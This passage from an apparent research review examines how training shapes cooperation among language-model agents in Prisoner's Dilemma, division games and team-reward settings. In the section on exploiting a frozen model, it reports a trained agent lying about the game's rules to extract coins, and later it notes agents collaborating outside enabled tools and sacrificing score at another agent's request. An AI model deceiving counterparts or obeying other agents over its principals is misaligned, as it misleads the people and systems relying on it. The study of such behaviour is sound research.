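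Models also cooperated less when Liu and colleagues extended the visible history from 2 rounds to 40. Cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in aligned models. The fall was larger than the base model's in six of the seven model families after fine-tuning, and in six of the seven after alignment. Most of the difference was present after fine-tuning, and the further change after alignment was small enough that it could be due to chance.

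Liu and colleagues suggest that models may react to each other's defections and then fail to resume cooperating. A removal test should therefore keep the visible history the same length in every arm. Otherwise, cooperation could fall as the conversation grows, even if the rewards and the model's parameters stay the same.

Asking a model for a single decision can also be misleading. In the public goods game, aligned models contributed about 9 percentage points more often than fine-tuned ones when asked once, but about 1 point less often in repeated play. The prospect of future rewards also had little effect on contributions. Models contributed 73% of the time when another round was likely, and 74% when Liu and colleagues told them the current round was the last, where self-interest can't explain contributing.

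Liu and colleagues followed one model family through seven training stages. A late stage of reinforcement learning for following instructions raised cooperation again, but a long history still reduced the model's cooperation more than it reduced the base version's. All these results come from comparing released models. They show that cooperation changes during ordinary training, but because the stages differ in both data and objective, they can't show which support taught a model to cooperate or what would happen without it.

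### Three games for language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues) comes closer to a continued-learning test. It trains existing chat models against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own score. It uses three games of ten rounds each and reports similar results for games of random length.

- **The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.** Here R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. The prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game, which makes it harder for a model to rely on descriptions of the game in its training text.
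- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both can see all the values. At least one kind of item is worth more to one agent than to the other. The agents state how many of each they want, and if they ask for more than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends a message, then both request coins at the same time. They see each other's hands and requests after the round.

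In Trust-and-Split, the group does best if the agents report their hands honestly and the winner takes every coin. Each agent wins half the time, so each earns an average of 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, or 27.5 on average. An agent that always asks for all ten averages 52.5 against a partner that asks for coins only when it wins, and the partner averages 25.

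For these two strategies, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 50, S = 25, T = 52.5 and P = 27.5. Greed and fear are both only 2.5, while defecting against a cooperator lowers the cooperator's payoff by 25. By the earlier formula, a sharing weight of just over 1/11 would make cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does.

### Drift on individual rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began with an average reward above the 1 point that mutual defection earns, then drifted down to it. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy play before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. Agents in Split No-Comm learned to ask for as much as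 possible of every item. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

The starting scores are weak evidence that the models tended to cooperate before training. Two agents choosing at random in this Prisoner's Dilemma would average 2.25 points each, well above mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen model whose learning had stalled near its starting policy scored about 27, almost the same as greedy play. To show that training removed cooperation, an experimenter should record how often the model cooperated at the start, as well as its score.

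In Trust-and-Split, the researchers also trained agents on a shared reward, the sum of both scores, using the same algorithm and the same Qwen model. These agents became almost perfectly cooperative, so it was the individual rewards, rather than further training alone, that made the other agents greedy.

### Pairing the cooperators with greedy agents

The researchers then froze the trained agents and paired them with different partners. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs of each kind. Some agents had trained with Advantage Alignment, which teaches agents to return both help and harm.

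| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Individual rewards | Individual rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Individual rewards | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual rewards | 26.2 | 30.0 |

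The agents trained on summed rewards earned almost the maximum of 50 when paired with each other. With greedy partners they earned 17.5, less than the 25 they could have earned by asking for every coin when they had the winning hand and none when they didn't. They must sometimes have asked for fewer than all the coins even with the winning hand, so greedy partners could exploit their cooperation.

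Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners. They also took more than an equal share from the unconditional cooperators, so they did more than cooperate and defend themselves.

Their average with each other was 41.6, but two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, and possibly no run scored near 41.6. Two seeds also stayed greedy in Split No-Comm, and one was unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

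The researchers traced the poor runs to a mismatch that developed between the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs while playing and those used in training. This led to bad updates and replies that broke the required format. Removal tests on language models should count such replies separately, because a model that has lost the ability to answer properly can look like one that has stopped cooperating.

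The method has not yet worked outside the Qwen 2.5 family. When the researchers tried it on Olmo 3, another open model, with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

When agents trained without the Advantage Alignment term from the start, all three seeds became greedy in every game, even though the agents still trained against older versions of themselves. The term therefore helps create cooperation. No run removed it after agents had learned to cooperate, so it is unknown whether cooperation would last without it.

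### Training a new agent to exploit a frozen model

The researchers also trained new Qwen agents, on their own rewards, against a single frozen opponent in Trust-and-Split.

One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. The new agent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more while GPT-OSS-120B earned less. It had learned to lie about the rules, claiming in some games that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. The pattern held on average over three runs. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, the agent began to exploit it after about 150 steps.

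The new agent learned to cooperate instead when it trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, based on an average over eight runs. Cooperating now increased its own reward, because these opponents retaliated when it asked for too much.

The comparison shows that a frozen language model can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but the two opponents differed in experience as well as in willingness to retaliate. The Advantage Alignment agents had practised this game for hundreds of steps, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had only the prompt. A frozen agent trained on summed rewards would have been a closer match for the Advantage Alignment agents, since it had also practised the game but had not been trained to retaliate.

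### The retraining that nobody ran

No experiment, including those in the appendices, retrained the summed-reward cooperators on individual rewards. The models that drifted toward greed had never had a shared reward, and the cooperators were not trained further once they had learned to cooperate. Judging by the payoffs, retraining would make the cooperators greedy, because asking for more coins raises an agent's own score and these cooperators do little to punish it. How quickly this would happen is unknown.

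The researchers released their code, and the test would need fairly little compute. A Trust-and-Split run takes about 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so eight runs that switch to individual rewards and eight that keep the summed ones would take about 770 processor-hours. The same test in the Prisoner's Dilemma would take about 96 processor-hours.

The training method could make cooperation look more durable than it is. It plays a group of games from the same random starting conditions and reinforces the actions in games that scored better than the others. It has no critic, so an outdated critic can't distort the first updates, but if every game in the group ends in full cooperation, all the scores are equal and the agents learn nothing. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects once in 100,000 rounds. With 128 ten-round games per batch, only about one batch in 40 would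 contain a defection. Near-certain policies are already slow to change, and this would slow them further. Starting some copies at a lower rate of cooperation would help with this too.

The other feature is a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which in both division games was the original chat model. If an experimenter restarted training with the cooperative checkpoint as the reference, the penalty would itself discourage agents from giving up cooperation. Both arms should keep the original reference, and an extra pair of arms without the penalty would show how much the penalty matters.

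### A model trained on a collective reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on team rewards. One copy of the model acts as a chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists for tasks such as writing software. Training reinforces every agent's actions according to the team's result, without trying to work out each agent's contribution. During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

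The researchers also tested the model outside its teams, in games where each agent has its own payoff. They froze checkpoints saved between training steps 50 and 200 and had groups of agents play them.

| Test | Step 50 | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of endowment contributed | about half | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150, about half at step 200 |
| Public goods with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% throughout |
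| Stag hunt: agents choosing stag | 98% | 56% by the end |

Cooperation in these games did not increase steadily during training, although the team reward stayed in place throughout. In the public goods game, agents from every checkpoint contributed generously at first, but those from later checkpoints often stopped before the end. Nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards, compared with 23% at step 100. Contributions stayed high when agents could punish one another, so agents from later checkpoints could still cooperate when the game itself gave them an incentive.

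The stag hunt result is more surprising, because hunting together is an equilibrium. The hunt needs six of eight agents, while hunting hare guarantees 4 tokens. Agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed tokens in their written reasoning, which did not become more openly selfish. Their caution can be sensible once others are cautious too. If each of the other seven independently chooses stag with probability 0.56, an agent that joins them succeeds only about a third of the time, compared with almost always when the probability is 0.98.

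Helpfulness towards teammates also did not extend to everyone. In another game, agents could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against a rival team or put them in a pool that benefited all eight players. They never put more than 1% of the tokens in the common pool. They cut their spending against rivals from 56% at step 50 to between 10% and 12% at the last checkpoints, but the share they kept rose from 20% to roughly half.

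Zarov and colleagues tested the model in unfamiliar games with its weights frozen and did not retrain it on separate rewards, so the results show how collective training carried over to those games, not whether its effects would last under such retraining. They also did not compare it with a matching model trained to work alone on the same tasks, so the changes could come from the collective reward or from any long course of reinforcement learning.

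### Collaboration without the usual tools

In a 2026 technical report, OpenAI stated that agents in rare cases found ways to collaborate during training even when it had not enabled their collaboration tool. It attributed this to generalization from multi-agent training. Training then reinforced the behaviour, so this does not show that cooperation lasts after the rewards for it are removed.

Some agents have given up their own score to help others. Online commentators have suggested that these agents learned to do so from a reward based on the whole group's results, and kept the habit when each was scored alone. Others reply that even without a group reward, a model trained to follow instructions it finds in its surroundings might give up its score because another agent asked it to. Both explanations are guesses, since outsiders can't inspect the training.

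An experiment could test whether language-model agents help each other because they were trained on group rewards or because they follow instructions. The experimenter would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one on group rewards and one on individual rewards, then freeze both and score every agent separately. Helping would benefit the group a great deal in some trials and hardly at all in others, and another agent would ask for help in half of each kind. If group rewards are responsible, the copy trained on them should help more than the other, even when nobody asks, and mostly when the benefit is large. If instruction-following is responsible, both copies should help when asked, even when the group hardly benefits.
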